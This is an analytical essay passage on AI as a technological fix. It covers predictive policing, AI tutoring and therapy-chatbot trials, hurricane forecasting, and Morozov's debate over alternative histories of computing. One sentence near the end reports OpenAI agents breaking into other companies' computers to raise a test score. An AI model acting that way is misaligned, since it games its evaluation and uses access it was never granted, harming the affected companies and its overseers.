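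Morozov's worry about hidden bias was reasonable. In 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo analysed millions of PredPol forecasts that they had found on an unsecured server, and reported that the software sent police most often to neighbourhoods with more poor, Black and Latino residents. They could do this only because the company had guarded its data poorly, which also supports his complaint about secrecy. Benbouzid (2016) thought the greater danger was that the software would leave some residents without police protection. That could happen where people don't report crimes, because unreported burglaries never enter the formula.

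Morozov overestimated what the PredPol software could do. Benbouzid went back to a seismologist behind the original algorithm and concluded that PredPol owed its success more to marketing than to prediction.

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, an early customer, banned predictive policing that year. Geolitica, the company behind PredPol, closed at the end of 2023, but predictive policing continues. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned the use of profiling alone to predict that a particular person will commit a crime, but it still allows predictions about places. In August 2025 the British government announced plans for a crime-prediction map of England and Wales by 2030.

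### Three AI tutors

Andreessen imagined a patient AI tutor for every child. In 2026 researchers published three large trials of tools close to what he described, with different results. They measured the effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely scores are spread, which allows comparisons between different tests. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

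In Sierra Leone the problem was a shortage of teaching. Enrolment rose steeply after the government began paying for all students' schooling in 2018, but qualified teachers are scarce, and fewer than two-thirds of students finish junior secondary school. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial there with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 schools. Half of the classrooms, chosen at random, spent two of their four weekly lessons using Gemini's Guided Learning, which gives students mostly questions and seldom solutions. After eight weeks these classrooms had gained 0.26 SD more than the others on tests that an outside firm wrote and marked, with a wide margin of error (0.03 to 0.49).

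Stronger students gained more. Google estimates that a student who started one standard deviation (SD) above the average would have gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below it would have gained only about 0.06 SD. Students took the test right after the lessons, so the trial doesn't show how long the gains lasted. It also can't separate the effect of Gemini from the effects of the tablets or computers, pair work, and new lesson plan that the Gemini classrooms also received.

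*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial at 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils who had fallen behind in mathematics were already getting extra help in short daily small-group sessions. The researchers randomly chose some year groups to use Khan Academy's online exercises and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints but withholds answers, during these sessions. The other year groups kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and other software. Khan Academy raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or an estimated 0.14 standard deviations for a pupil who took part all year.

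Sal Khan's *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* emphasises an effect of 0.14. That is a fair estimate of what the whole programme can do for pupils who stay in it, but Oreopoulos and Low point out that the same exercises produce similar gains without AI. Although 96% of pupils tried the AI tutor, the median pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but pupils did not use it detectably more.

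The third trial took place at the University of Maryland, where the provost wanted evidence before offering an AI assistant to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, randomly gave the assistant to 15 of 30 instructors, whose courses had 2,379 students in all. It drew its answers from materials the instructor had chosen. Where the researchers could compare sections of the same course, students with access finished with grades 0.37 SD lower and participated much less in online activities such as quizzes and discussions. The estimated losses were more than twice as large among students who were the first in their family to attend university.

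The assistant probably did not cause most of this. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those used it only once. If it harmed only its users, they would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations each to produce the average loss, enough to move a middle-ranked student to the bottom 1% of the class. Instructors normally decide both the grades and how much online work to set. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could have produced much of the gap. A common exam would have been a better measure of learning.

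### Who makes students use the tutor

Much of the difference between Sierra Leone and the two American trials comes from who decided that students would use the AI. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the topic, wrote the first prompts, put students in pairs and led a discussion afterwards, and 69% of students reached the 12 hours that the researchers had asked for. In Tennessee, the sessions were compulsory, but students didn't have to ask the tutor for help. In Maryland, students could ignore the assistant, and at the end of the term only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying one. Google stresses that its intervention was "not a technological fix" and that the teachers' work was as essential as Gemini.

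The comparison groups also differed. A structured tablet lesson adds a lot where teachers are scarce, but less for a group of four to eight pupils who already have an adult and, in most of the Tennessee schools, other practice software.

The AI's ability to teach seems to matter less. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate entrance exam, gained as much from AI tutors as from human ones. Those students were taking part in a study and had a lesson to work through. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes a trial in which instructors designed AI teaching tools and their students scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on exams taken mostly on paper and under supervision. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI in university courses generally harms learning.

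But a teacher's involvement doesn't guarantee success. FutureEd describes a trial that gave AI assistants to teachers, in which students became less motivated and those with weaker teachers also scored lower on their final exams. In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), having a human tutor sit with young children and encourage them increased their use of an AI reading program by only one to four minutes a week and did not improve their achievement. The adult has to organise the work as well as be present. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found the most promising results when AI help was part of exercises that made students work through their mistakes.

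These trials support Morozov's criticism with evidence of a kind he seldom supplied. Supporters of AI tutoring described the problem as a shortage of tutors that software could fix cheaply. When software made tutoring plentiful in Tennessee, it turned out that pupils who are behind often don't ask for help. The supporters' description left out that a good human tutor notices when a child is confused but says nothing.

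### Chatbots as therapists

Developers of therapy chatbots also start from a shortage of providers. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College has estimated that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available mental health provider. In March 2025 Jacobson, Michael Heinz and colleagues published the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, Therabot, which they had developed. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave half the chatbot for four weeks and put the others on a waiting list.

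On a 27-point symptom scale, scores fell by 6.1 points among people with depression who were given the chatbot Therabot and by 2.6 points among those on a waiting list. Therabot helped, but people who went without it improved by more than two-fifths as much. Press reports usually quoted an average fall of 51%, which includes the improvement that would have happened anyway. Staff also read the conversations, a protection that an unsupervised chatbot would lack. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct unsuitable replies.

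Chatbots look less impressive in tougher comparisons. In a Ukrainian trial of 104 women with anxiety disorders, a chatbot called Friend reduced anxiety by 30 to 35% over eight weeks, while sessions with a human therapist three times a week reduced it by 45 to 50%. The British company Limbic gave 540 people with symptoms of anxiety or depression either its AI app or a digital workbook. People used the app far more, but symptoms improved by about the same amount in both groups.

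A chatbot therefore seems better than nothing and worse than frequent sessions with a therapist, so its value depends on what care a person would otherwise get. Many people would get none, and they are already talking to general chatbots that nobody has tested as therapy. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, which protects people from bad AI therapy but doesn't give them access to a good therapist.

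A symptom score doesn't measure the causes of scarce care. Many American therapists refuse insurance because insurers pay them too little, and a chatbot doesn't change those rates. Limbic's other product helps people in England refer themselves to human therapists. In an observational study by its developers, referrals rose by 15% at health services that used it and by 6% at similar services that did not. The tool's design assumes that the problem is reaching care, and it helps only if the health service has enough therapists to see the extra patients.

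### A problem with an agreed test

Hurricane forecasters have a simple measure of success. After a storm, the US National Hurricane Center calculates the distance between where it said the centre would be and where it was, and everyone along the coast wants that distance to be small.

AI has improved these forecasts quickly. AFP reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, calculated in September that DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths better than the Center's official forecasts that season, by up to 30% five days ahead. This case comes closest to supporting the claim that AI is good whoever controls it, but people benefit partly because a public agency uses the model and publishes its forecasts for free.

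People agree that storms should be forecast accurately, but accurate forecasts solve only part of the problem of protecting people. In September 2024, forecasters predicted Hurricane Helene's path well and warned of catastrophic flooding in the southern Appalachians. The storm still killed about 250 people in the United States, many of them in the mountains of North Carolina. The reasons included where people had built their homes, which roads flooded, and whether anyone had persuaded them to leave. Weinberg called the work of helping such people social engineering.

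| Case | Problem as posed | Design and sample | Result | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Where to send patrols | Random choice each day between software and analyst, three divisions | 7.4% less crime | Effects on the people who live there |
| Shreveport | Where to fight property crime | Three districts with forecasts, three without | No detectable reduction | Effects too small for six districts to show |
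| Plainfield | Where crime will happen | 23,631 forecasts for squares without patrols | Under 0.5% correct | Unreported crime, deterrence |
| Sierra Leone | Too little teaching | 48 classrooms, 1,763 students, eight weeks | +0.26 SD | How long gains last, which part of the package worked |
| Tennessee | Too few tutors | 18 schools, two years | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | Pupils' reasons for not asking for help |
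| Maryland | Students need help on demand | 30 instructors, 2,379 students | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course | Learning, as distinct from grades |
| Therabot | Too few therapists | 210 adults, four weeks, waiting list | Depression 3.5 points lower than on the waiting list | Comparison with human care, unsupervised risk |
| Hurricanes | Where the storm will go | Forecast positions against actual ones | Up to 30% better at five days | Who can leave, and who does |

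The policing and therapy cases show that AI's success in the table doesn't depend only on whether people agree about the problem. PredPol's forecasts were poor in Plainfield, even though whether a burglary happened in a particular square is as easy to check as where a storm went. Therabot improved the symptoms of depression, a condition whose causes people disagree about deeply.

A better explanation for the results is how much each tool depends on people's behaviour. A forecast doesn't change a storm's course, and instruments record the storm's path whether or not anyone reports it. Burglars, however, can avoid a patrol, and their victims may not call the police. Khanmigo needed pupils to admit that they were confused, while Therabot's users were volunteers who wanted help and spent more than six hours with it on average. This is close to Weinberg's original idea that a technological fix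 works because it asks few people to change what they do. Hurricane forecasters, for example, only had to replace one set of numbers with a better one.

An agreed test makes mistakes easier to discover. Hurricane forecasters learn within days how far off a model was, and they can compare all their models at the end of each season. The police forces that bought PredPol's forecasts had no such routine. They had been buying them for more than a decade when The Markup published its check of the forecasts for one small city, and the company had closed by the end of that year.

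### A partial fix now

The strongest reply to Morozov is that people should use a tool even though it leaves out important causes of a problem. Students who were 13 when the Sierra Leone trial began will be adults before their country has trained enough mathematics teachers. The government already spends more than a fifth of its budget on making school free, so nobody can fairly accuse it of buying tablets to avoid paying for education. If eight weeks of lessons with Gemini really do move a typical student from the 50th to the 60th percentile, withholding them because teachers would be better doesn't help that student.

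Oreopoulos and Low put the price of Khan Academy in Tennessee at about $15 a pupil each year, against several thousand dollars for intensive human tutoring, which raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. If a tutor costs $3,000, the same money would buy the software for 200 pupils, each gaining perhaps 0.07 standard deviations. A school with $15 to spend on each child can't afford the tutoring.

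Morozov could accept most of this, because he has never advocated doing nothing. He worries that officials will stop at the cheap remedy. None of these trials followed what schools or insurers did with their budgets afterwards, so they can't show whether he is right. But reforms fail to come for different reasons. In Sierra Leone, reform is slow because the country is poor. In the United States, school districts and insurers could pay for more tutors and therapists, so when they say this will never happen, they are partly predicting their own decisions. Accepting that prediction is defeatism about politics, much like the defeatism about technology that Morozov attacks.

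A partial fix also has to work, and PredPol's forecasts for Plainfield did not. If it does work, it has to keep the conditions that made it work. The pupils in Tennessee gained because a school gave them time every day to practise in a small group with an adult in the room. A district that kept the $15 software but cut the sessions to save money would probably lose most of the gain.

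## Could AI take a different form?

The tutors, therapy chatbots and crime forecasts in those trials worked towards goals that somebody else had set, such as a higher test score or a correct prediction of the next burglary. Morozov thinks that computing did not have to develop this way. In *The AI We Deserve*, his 2024 essay in *Boston Review*, he searches the history of computing for alternatives. The magazine published the essay with eight replies and his response.

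### Realists and refuseniks

Morozov divides the people who want AI to be more democratic into realists and refuseniks. Realists accept that AI is here to stay and want to govern it better, for instance by making companies disclose their data or having governments run their own AI services. Refuseniks consider AI beyond repair because of its origins in Cold War research. To them, he says, democratising AI makes as much sense as trying to turn a British gentlemen's club into a workers' library.

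Morozov thinks that the realists, who accept AI in its present form, and the refuseniks, who condemn it, both treat that form as the only one AI could have. He has long made the same complaint about "the Internet", and now makes it against his own allies. He asks what computer scientists would have built if the Cold War had not shaped their work, a question he admits is utopian.

Morozov acknowledges that the division is rough. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, would count as realists because they want governments and civil society to build AI as a public good. But in *Trust Issues* (2024), their reply to Morozov, they also say that corporate control of AI was never inevitable. They reject the refuseniks' view for the same reason he does.

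### What the Cold War paid for

Morozov's history begins with the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw developed in 1957 with support from RAND, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force. The program compared the present situation with the goal, looked for an operation that would reduce the difference, and repeated this until no difference remained. Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent taking a child to nursery school. The parent has to cover a distance, which calls for a car. The car won't start, so the next goal is a new battery. A program like this can plan how to get the battery, but it cannot evaluate whether the child would be better off at home that day.

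Morozov thinks AI's pioneers mistook instrumental reason, which takes a goal as given and looks for efficient means to it, for intelligence as a whole. They had borrowed from cybernetics the idea that a thermostat "pursues" a temperature. Cyberneticians used such comparisons to study the brain, he says, whereas AI researchers came to define intelligence as whatever a computer could do in pursuit of a goal. This definition suited their funders, the corporations, government agencies and armed forces that he calls the Efficiency Lobby, which wanted to automate clerical work and process intelligence data faster. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", later wrote that the scientific establishment "was only minimally, if at all, consulted".

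Morozov thinks even AI's critics accepted this definition. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that nobody could write down the rules of a skill such as hammering, but he did not ask whether there is more to intelligence than completing a task like driving in a nail. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist whom Dreyfus influenced, gave up trying to make computers imitate people and worked with Fernando Flores on the Coordinator, an office program of the 1980s. It asked users to label each message, for example as a request or a promise, so that colleagues knew how to respond. Morozov considers the Coordinator a better tool for the same purpose.

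Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, makes the most serious objection to this history in the *Boston Review* forum. The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, also paid for work that was not aimed at replacing human judgement. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing office, wanted "man-computer symbiosis". He funded Douglas Engelbart, who developed the mouse and early tools for working together on a screen, and the research behind the network that became the Internet. Tang adds that after protests against the Vietnam War, Congress barred the military from funding basic research without a direct military use. Licklider believed that corporations would take over networking when the government withdrew, so on this account opposition to military money made computing narrower.

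Schneier and Sanders think that military funders influenced AI less than they influenced the Internet, because for decades AI mostly did not work. Morozov's reply did not address this argument and repeated that Cold War AI was a project to entrench instrumental reason. The evidence supports the weaker claim that military funders favoured goal-directed programs in AI but also paid for a different tradition elsewhere in computing. The important factor seems to have been how much freedom a funder gave its researchers.

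### A stone that suggests its own use

Morozov's model of another kind of intelligence comes from Hans Otto Storm, an American radio engineer and novelist. In an essay that the *Colorado Quarterly* published in 1953, after his death in 1941, Storm distinguished two ways of making things. In design, a builder starts with a plan for a house and chooses materials to fit it. Storm called the other way "eolithism", after eoliths, chipped stones that archaeologists once took for the earliest tools. He imagined a well-fed man strolling through a field of stones with nothing much on his mind. The man notices a stone that looks like a spearhead, which gives him the idea of making a spear. If the point breaks, he can use the stone for something else.

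Archaeologists now think that natural processes shaped most eoliths, but Storm's argument doesn't depend on the stones' origin. He wanted to show that people can find goals by handling things, and that someone doing this sees more uses in a stone than someone who needs a spear soon. Morozov calls this ability ecological reason, in which people's goals emerge from open-ended interaction with their surroundings. The students in Newcastle who began reading packaging labels after hearing their bin's camera click were doing something similar, since the designers had not planned the click.

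Winograd replied that Morozov's contrast between efficiency and play leaves out care, which is not a kind of intelligence, and he quoted the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn". He thought machines that play without caring would be no better than machines that work without caring. Schneier and Sanders defended problem solving and pointed out that Morozov himself uses AI for an explicit goal, learning languages.

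Morozov replied that they had misread him. He wrote that the stroller does have "long-term projects, ends, and problems to solve", and that care is central to how people respond to what they find. But his essay had said that eolithism involves no predefined problems and "no fixed goals to pursue", so his critics had read him accurately. His revised version is better, because a man who hunts for a living has a reason to notice spearheads even if he has no plan for this particular stone. The two kinds of reason then differ in how late a person may change their mind about what they are doing. Good engineers often change theirs, which makes ecological reason more common, and less foreign to the Efficiency Lobby, than the essay suggests.

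### An app made in an afternoon

Morozov's own example is an app he made for learning languages. He cannot write code, so he had ChatGPT do it, which took less than an afternoon. The app links three AI services to produce short stories around the words he keeps forgetting, with recordings in a native speaker's accent. In fifteen minutes it can make sixty stories in six languages, with hours of audio. He says that in more than twenty years of studying languages he has never used a tool this powerful.

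He also thinks he made it somewhat as Storm's stroller made the spear. He wasn't trying to solve a problem when he noticed a feature in one of the services he was using and wondered whether he could connect it to the other two. ChatGPT let him find out at once, and he compares it to a workshop where someone can test what a found stone is good for. This is a large concession, since a year earlier he had called such systems a refusal to grasp reality.

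He objects to the terms on which he used these tools. The audio service alone cost $99 a month. The app also serves only one person. Thousands of learners have probably made something similar, and each pays, and uses electricity, to generate sentences that others already have. He asks why OpenAI would encourage him to reuse other people's answers, since it earns money from every query.

He is right about the incentive, but it is not the only one. In October 2024 OpenAI began charging half price for input that a customer's program repeats, because processing it again takes less computing power. The discount doesn't involve sharing between customers, though nothing prevents them from sharing. Language learners have exchanged free flashcard sets for years through the open-source program Anki, and Morozov could publish his sixty stories in the same way. They would be less useful to others because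 they were written around his own gaps, so some of the waste he complains of comes from the personal service he enjoys. He acknowledges this trade-off and would give up some personalisation.

The musician Brian Eno had the opposite experience. Programs that write songs and make pictures intrigued him at first and then bored him, and he compared using them to "getting the postcard instead of the holiday". He had better results from cruder tools of his own that nudged him towards something unfamiliar. The two accounts are compatible, because Morozov enjoyed making the app, whereas the programs Eno tried did the making for him and left him to pick among the results.

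### The laboratory on Lewis Wharf

Morozov describes three historical attempts to use computers for something other than efficiency. In the first, the electrical engineer Avery Johnson and Warren Brodey, the psychiatrist Morozov wrote about in his dissertation, set up the Environmental Ecology Lab on a Boston wharf in late 1967. According to Sense of Rebellion's *Manifesto for the Environmental Ecology Lab*, an anonymous backer paid about half a dozen people for a year and a half and asked for no commitment in return. They had two computers and "an avalanche of tools and materials".

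The founders wanted machines that responded to people. They imagined a television that changed according to where the viewer looked, and a device called Telegrasp that would let two people hold hands at a distance. The manifesto says many of the devices had worked as prototypes, some in ways that only the inventor could recognise. It admits that if the founders had working models to hand, they "would not have to talk".

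Brodey and Johnson built an electronic environment from automatic switches, programmed lights and electric eyes. According to Sense of Rebellion's *Ecology Tool & Toy*, it was "a crashing bore", and they concluded that nobody could yet program variety. When the money ran out in 1969, they moved to a quarry in New Hampshire, where they made an inflatable toy worm and a clock that people read by touch.

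Morozov says the lab failed because its founders, as hippies and opponents of the war, had no interest in working with the Efficiency Lobby and took no steps towards a political alternative. The manifesto contradicts the first reason, saying they paused partly "to look outward toward industry and other sources of funds". Brodey also wrote for a management magazine and told the reporter he was looking for well-managed factories. They seem to have been willing to sell, but had little that a factory could make. Morozov is the lab's main historian, and both documents come from the website of his podcast about it, so there is no independent account to compare with his.

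The electronic environment bored its makers because the equipment of 1969 could not surprise them. Generative AI surprises people easily. Brodey and Johnson might have got further with it, which suggests that the lab's machines held it back at least as much as its politics did.

### Cybersyn

Morozov's second case is much better documented. Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970, promising to reach socialism by democratic means. In its first year, his government took over dozens of large companies, which it then had to run. In July 1971 Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation who would later work with Winograd, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and cybernetician, to ask for help. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* describes what followed.

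The project had four parts. A network of telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines, linked the nationalised firms to Santiago. The government had found 400 of the machines unused in storage there. Software called Cyberstride compared each factory's figures with their usual range. The third part was a simulator of the whole economy, and the fourth was an operations room with seven chairs, screens on the walls and large buttons that users could thump.

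Beer meant the system to protect the factories' independence. Engineers chose about five figures to watch in each plant, such as its energy use or the share of workers who were absent. If a figure moved out of its range, the system would at first warn only the plant's manager. Higher officials would hear of it only if the manager did not fix the problem within an agreed time. But one of the leading Chilean engineers recalled that in practice his office processed the figures every afternoon and sent the results to the development corporation without telling the managers.

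The telex network was the most useful part of the project. In October 1972 truck owners opposed to the government went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. Officials used the network to find out which roads were open and to direct fuel and materials, sending about 2,000 messages a day. One official credited it with coordinating 200 loyal trucks while 40,000 drivers were on strike. The government survived the strike, but Flores came to believe that no such system could fix inflation, hoarding or the lack of foreign credit. The military overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, and the project ended with his government.

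In *The AI We Deserve*, Morozov describes a plan in which workers "would use" the tools in the operations room to make decisions as managers, but the room never went into operation and the simulator never got beyond experiments. According to Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), Chile never completely implemented the system. Engineers were supposed to model each factory together with its workers, but many talked down to them or dealt only with the managers, and most workers did not know that the system existed. One engineer who modelled textile plants wrote that none of the managers he had met cared about the central idea, and that they wanted better tools for managing as before.

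Chile's experience is awkward for Morozov's main lesson from Latin America, that people should settle the political problem before the technical one. Chile had a government committed to giving workers power and a designer who said that nobody was better qualified to model a plant than the people who worked in it, but the engineers went to the managers anyway. If politics has to come first, it also has to influence whom engineers consult when they visit factories.

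### Numerical experiments

The third case is Oscar Varsavsky, an Argentine mathematician. In 1962 he organised a group at the University of Buenos Aires to build computer models of whole societies, and the first was running by 1963. He called the method numerical experimentation. He used the models to compare several possible futures, which he called styles of development, while other planners used models to forecast one. The styles Morozov lists include "authoritarian", "company-centric" and "people-centric". Varsavsky and a colleague also modelled Thomas More's *Utopia*.

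An invented example shows how the method works. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, and every unit it invests raises yearly output by a quarter of a unit. In one style people consume 80 units and invest 20, so the economy grows by 5% a year. In another they consume 70 and invest 30, and it grows by 7.5%. After *t* years, people consume 80 × 1.05^*t* in the first style and 70 × 1.075^*t* in the second. They consume less in the second style through year five and more from year six. The model can't settle which style is preferable, since that depends on how hard the years of lower consumption would be and who would bear them. It only shows that a politician can't honestly promise the higher growth without those years. Varsavsky's models made such comparisons for many more quantities, including schooling and population.

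Some of this work was practical. Mariátegui's *How to Non-Organize* describes how the university's Institute of Calculus simulated different courses for rivers in western Argentina to compare the social and political effects of each. After a military coup in 1966, police beat professors and students in the university's buildings, and most of the institute's staff resigned. Varsavsky kept building such models abroad, mainly in Venezuela. He died in 1976, the year Argentina had another coup.

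Governments never used the models much. Jacovkis, in *Los comienzos de la Informática en Argentina*, finds little sign that Argentine administrations wanted to use computers widely. *Cálculo político e planejamento*, a study of Varsavsky's models, questions how valid they were as a guide to political decisions. The Bariloche Foundation, another Argentine group that Morozov mentions, did better for a while. In the 1970s it built a world model to answer *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which had warned that growth would have to stop. The Argentines asked instead how the world could use its resources to meet everybody's needs, and UNESCO used their model to teach planners in Paris. Their companion model for Latin America failed, and Grondona, in *El Modelo para América Latina*, blames quarrels among its leaders, lack of money and resistance from Brazil.

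Morozov says that these projects shared an understanding that Latin America had to break with the agenda of the rich countries. Jacovkis finds no working relationship between Cybersyn, Varsavsky's models and the Bariloche model. The projects also all drew on work from the United States. Varsavsky got the idea for his models from Edward Holland, an American who had built a model of an India-like economy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Holland wrote it in DYNAMO, a programming language from the group of Jay Forrester, who had earlier helped to build the computers for American air defence. Cybersyn's simulator also used DYNAMO, as did the model behind *The Limits to Growth*. This is good evidence against the refuseniks, because people used a tool with Cold War origins for quite different purposes. It is weaker evidence for breaking with the rich countries, since the Latin Americans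 borrowed what was useful.

### Which politics?

Several of the replies took up Morozov's conclusion that a different AI would need a "radical political project". Wendy Liu, a former software engineer, agreed that the hard part is politics. She argued that enthusiasts such as Andreessen avoid the question of whose values a system serves. A sales bot, for example, pushes extra purchases because a company wants money, not because pushing them is intelligent. Edward Ongweso Jr., who writes about technology and finance, called for heavier taxes on venture capitalists' gains, limits on their access to pension funds, and a public investment authority to fund experiments that venture capitalists would not.

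Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who run the AI Now Institute, doubted that being consulted would help people who have no power over AI companies. They wrote that when regulators invite nurses or tenants to comment on an AI system, companies can cite the comments as proof of public support and carry on. They also warned that governments' own AI programmes tend either to serve defence or to make only minor changes to what the industry is doing.

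Brian Merchant, a historian of the Luddites, thought refusal could lead to something better. Striking Hollywood screenwriters began by refusing AI, and in 2023 they won a contract that let them use it if they chose but barred studios from requiring it. This is the most useful example in the forum because it happened recently and did not require a new government. But the writers have an unusually strong union, as Merchant says, and most illustrators and copywriters are freelancers without one.

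Winograd asked what the radical project would be today, and warned that putting AI under the control of present governments might be no improvement. Morozov answered that it would resemble the Latin American projects, which drew on dependency theory, the view that poor countries stay poor because they trade and borrow technology on rich countries' terms. Each nation or region would look for a path of development outside capitalism. He conceded that it is hard to say what this would mean for the United States. He also dismissed Tang's examples from Japan and India as versions of capitalism with superficial local differences.

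That answer does not account for Taiwan, Tang's own country. In March 2024 its government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people about online scam advertisements, many of which used faked videos of celebrities. It then picked 447 volunteers to discuss remedies online in small groups, while software transcribed and summarised what they said. That summer the legislature passed a law requiring platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. The volunteers worked on defining the problem as well as solving it, which is what Morozov wants computers to help people do, and this did not require Taiwan to become less capitalist. But the question was narrow, and hardly anyone sided with the scammers. A discussion of who should own the platforms would have been much harder.

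### Did a workable alternative exist?

Ruth Starkman, who heard Morozov, Tang and Winograd debate at Stanford, worried that Morozov "risks romanticizing" lost alternatives without explaining why they failed. His cases do not prove that a workable alternative existed. Brodey and Johnson's devices barely worked, and Cybersyn's most successful part was its messaging system. Varsavsky's models ran, but few officials acted on them. The cases also do not prove that no alternative could have worked, because soldiers, not the market, ended Cybersyn and dispersed Varsavsky's institute, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their computing.

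In his reply, Morozov claimed less for his examples, saying that they give no roadmap and serve to "crack open our imagination". They do that, and Medina's history also supports the slightly stronger claim that a government's aims can change what engineers build. A different government led engineers to build a network that Chile's private firms had not built, with warnings meant to reach the people on the spot first.

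Several current projects are better evidence than defunct ones that AI could take a different form. Schneier and Sanders point to BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand researchers collaborated to train on a French public supercomputer in 2022, using computer time worth about €3 million. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model trained on text in more than a thousand languages, including Romansh. They published the model's weights, its training methods and the means to reconstruct its training data, from which they left out websites whose owners had objected. A company that fears lawsuits over its data or wants to protect its secrets has little reason to do the same.

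Apertus was well behind the best commercial models when it appeared, partly for lack of money. Ongweso counted $106 billion in equipment spending by four American companies in part of 2024 alone. Singapore's SEA-LION, a public model for the languages of Southeast Asia, is an example of how a small country can cope with these costs. Its first versions were trained from scratch, but later ones adapt models published by Meta and Google, and a version released in November 2025 is based on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore gets a better model for less money this way, but it depends on foreign companies continuing to give theirs away.

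These projects show that public bodies can own and build AI, but not that AI can take another form, since BLOOM, Apertus and SEA-LION are all conventional language models. Morozov might say that their makers had only added an adjective to "AI" without changing the technology. The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, in New Zealand, is closer to what he has in mind. In 2018 it asked its community to read phrases aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build a program that transcribes the Māori language, and refused to give them to outside companies. The method was ordinary machine learning, but the people who would use the program had provided the data, and their own organisation decided what the program was for.

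### Can a machine have ecological reason?

Morozov claims that it is logically impossible for a machine to exercise ecological reason, not just beyond present technology. He argues that nobody can write down the shifting web of meanings from which people's purposes arise. He also argues that a machine's interpretations of Rorschach inkblots would be hollow, because it has not been socialised in a way that would make the exercise meaningful.

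The first ground was already weak when he wrote, because an ability can sometimes be automated even if nobody can formalise it. Programmers never wrote down the rules for recognising a face, but neural networks learned to do it from examples. A few paragraphs later, he himself observes that language models rely more on data and statistics than on fixed rules.

Psychologists have a test that closely resembles Storm's field of stones. They name an ordinary object and ask for unusual uses for it. In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave this test to 256 people and three chatbots, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. On average the chatbots' answers scored higher for originality, though the best human answers matched or beat theirs. So a machine could already see a possible spear in a stone before Morozov published his essay, at least when someone named the stone and asked for uses.

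The systems of 2026 are less impressive at changing their own goals. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' computers that summer did something that looks eolithic, since they found a use for those computers that nobody had intended. But they did it to raise their score on a test, whereas Storm's stroller might have become interested in the computers and dropped the original goal. AI's major successes in mathematics that year were mostly answers to questions that people had asked, and Anthropic said in June that its models still struggled to decide which problems were worth solving. This fits Morozov's claim as a description of current systems, but it doesn't establish a logical barrier, which would remain however much the models improved. There is no reason yet to think that this limitation won't shrink as they do.

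His second ground is harder to refute, because it concerns what the answers mean to whoever gives them. Winograd was still making a similar point in 2025. *How Do We Stay Human in the Age of AI?* (2025), the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*'s notice of a talk he gave for it, describes AI's methods as "fundamentally disconnected from human concerns and meaning". No performance test could settle this, since a critic can call any answer hollow, however good it is. But Morozov's reason is that the machine *hasn't been* socialised, which is a fact about its history. A system that worked beside the same people for years, and remembered it, would have some such history. It is an open question whether anything would then matter to that system, and Morozov needs an argument that nothing ever could.

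His proposal doesn't depend on this point. He wants technology that helps more people find interests and purposes of their own, which he later called worldmaking. If a machine walked through the stonefield and brought back forty good ideas, the person who sent it would be no more practiced at coming up with ideas. Morozov's app raises the same difficulty on a small scale. He learned something by noticing that three services might fit together, but someone who now asks an AI system for the best way to learn German can get the finished app in a few minutes without having to notice that connection.

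## Who should direct AI: Morozov's dispute with Benanav and Weatherby

Once technology that helps people find their own purposes grows beyond a homemade app, it needs processors, staff and electricity, and somebody has to decide who gets them. Between December 2025 and early 2026, Morozov debated who that should be with two other writers on the left in The Ideas Letter, a magazine linked to the Open Society Foundations. Aaron Benanav, who teaches global development at Cornell University, wants elected boards to direct investment, including investment in AI. Leif Weatherby, who directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, thinks AI's logical use is to replace the executives who direct investment now.

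### Two currencies and an elected board

Benanav published his plan in two *New Left Review* essays in 2025. He criticizes capitalism for judging the economy by profit alone and Soviet-style socialism for judging it by total output alone. People also want clean air, decent work, free time and care when they are ill, and he doesn't think any single index can combine these. He wants an economy that pursues several aims at once and lets people argue openly about how to balance them.

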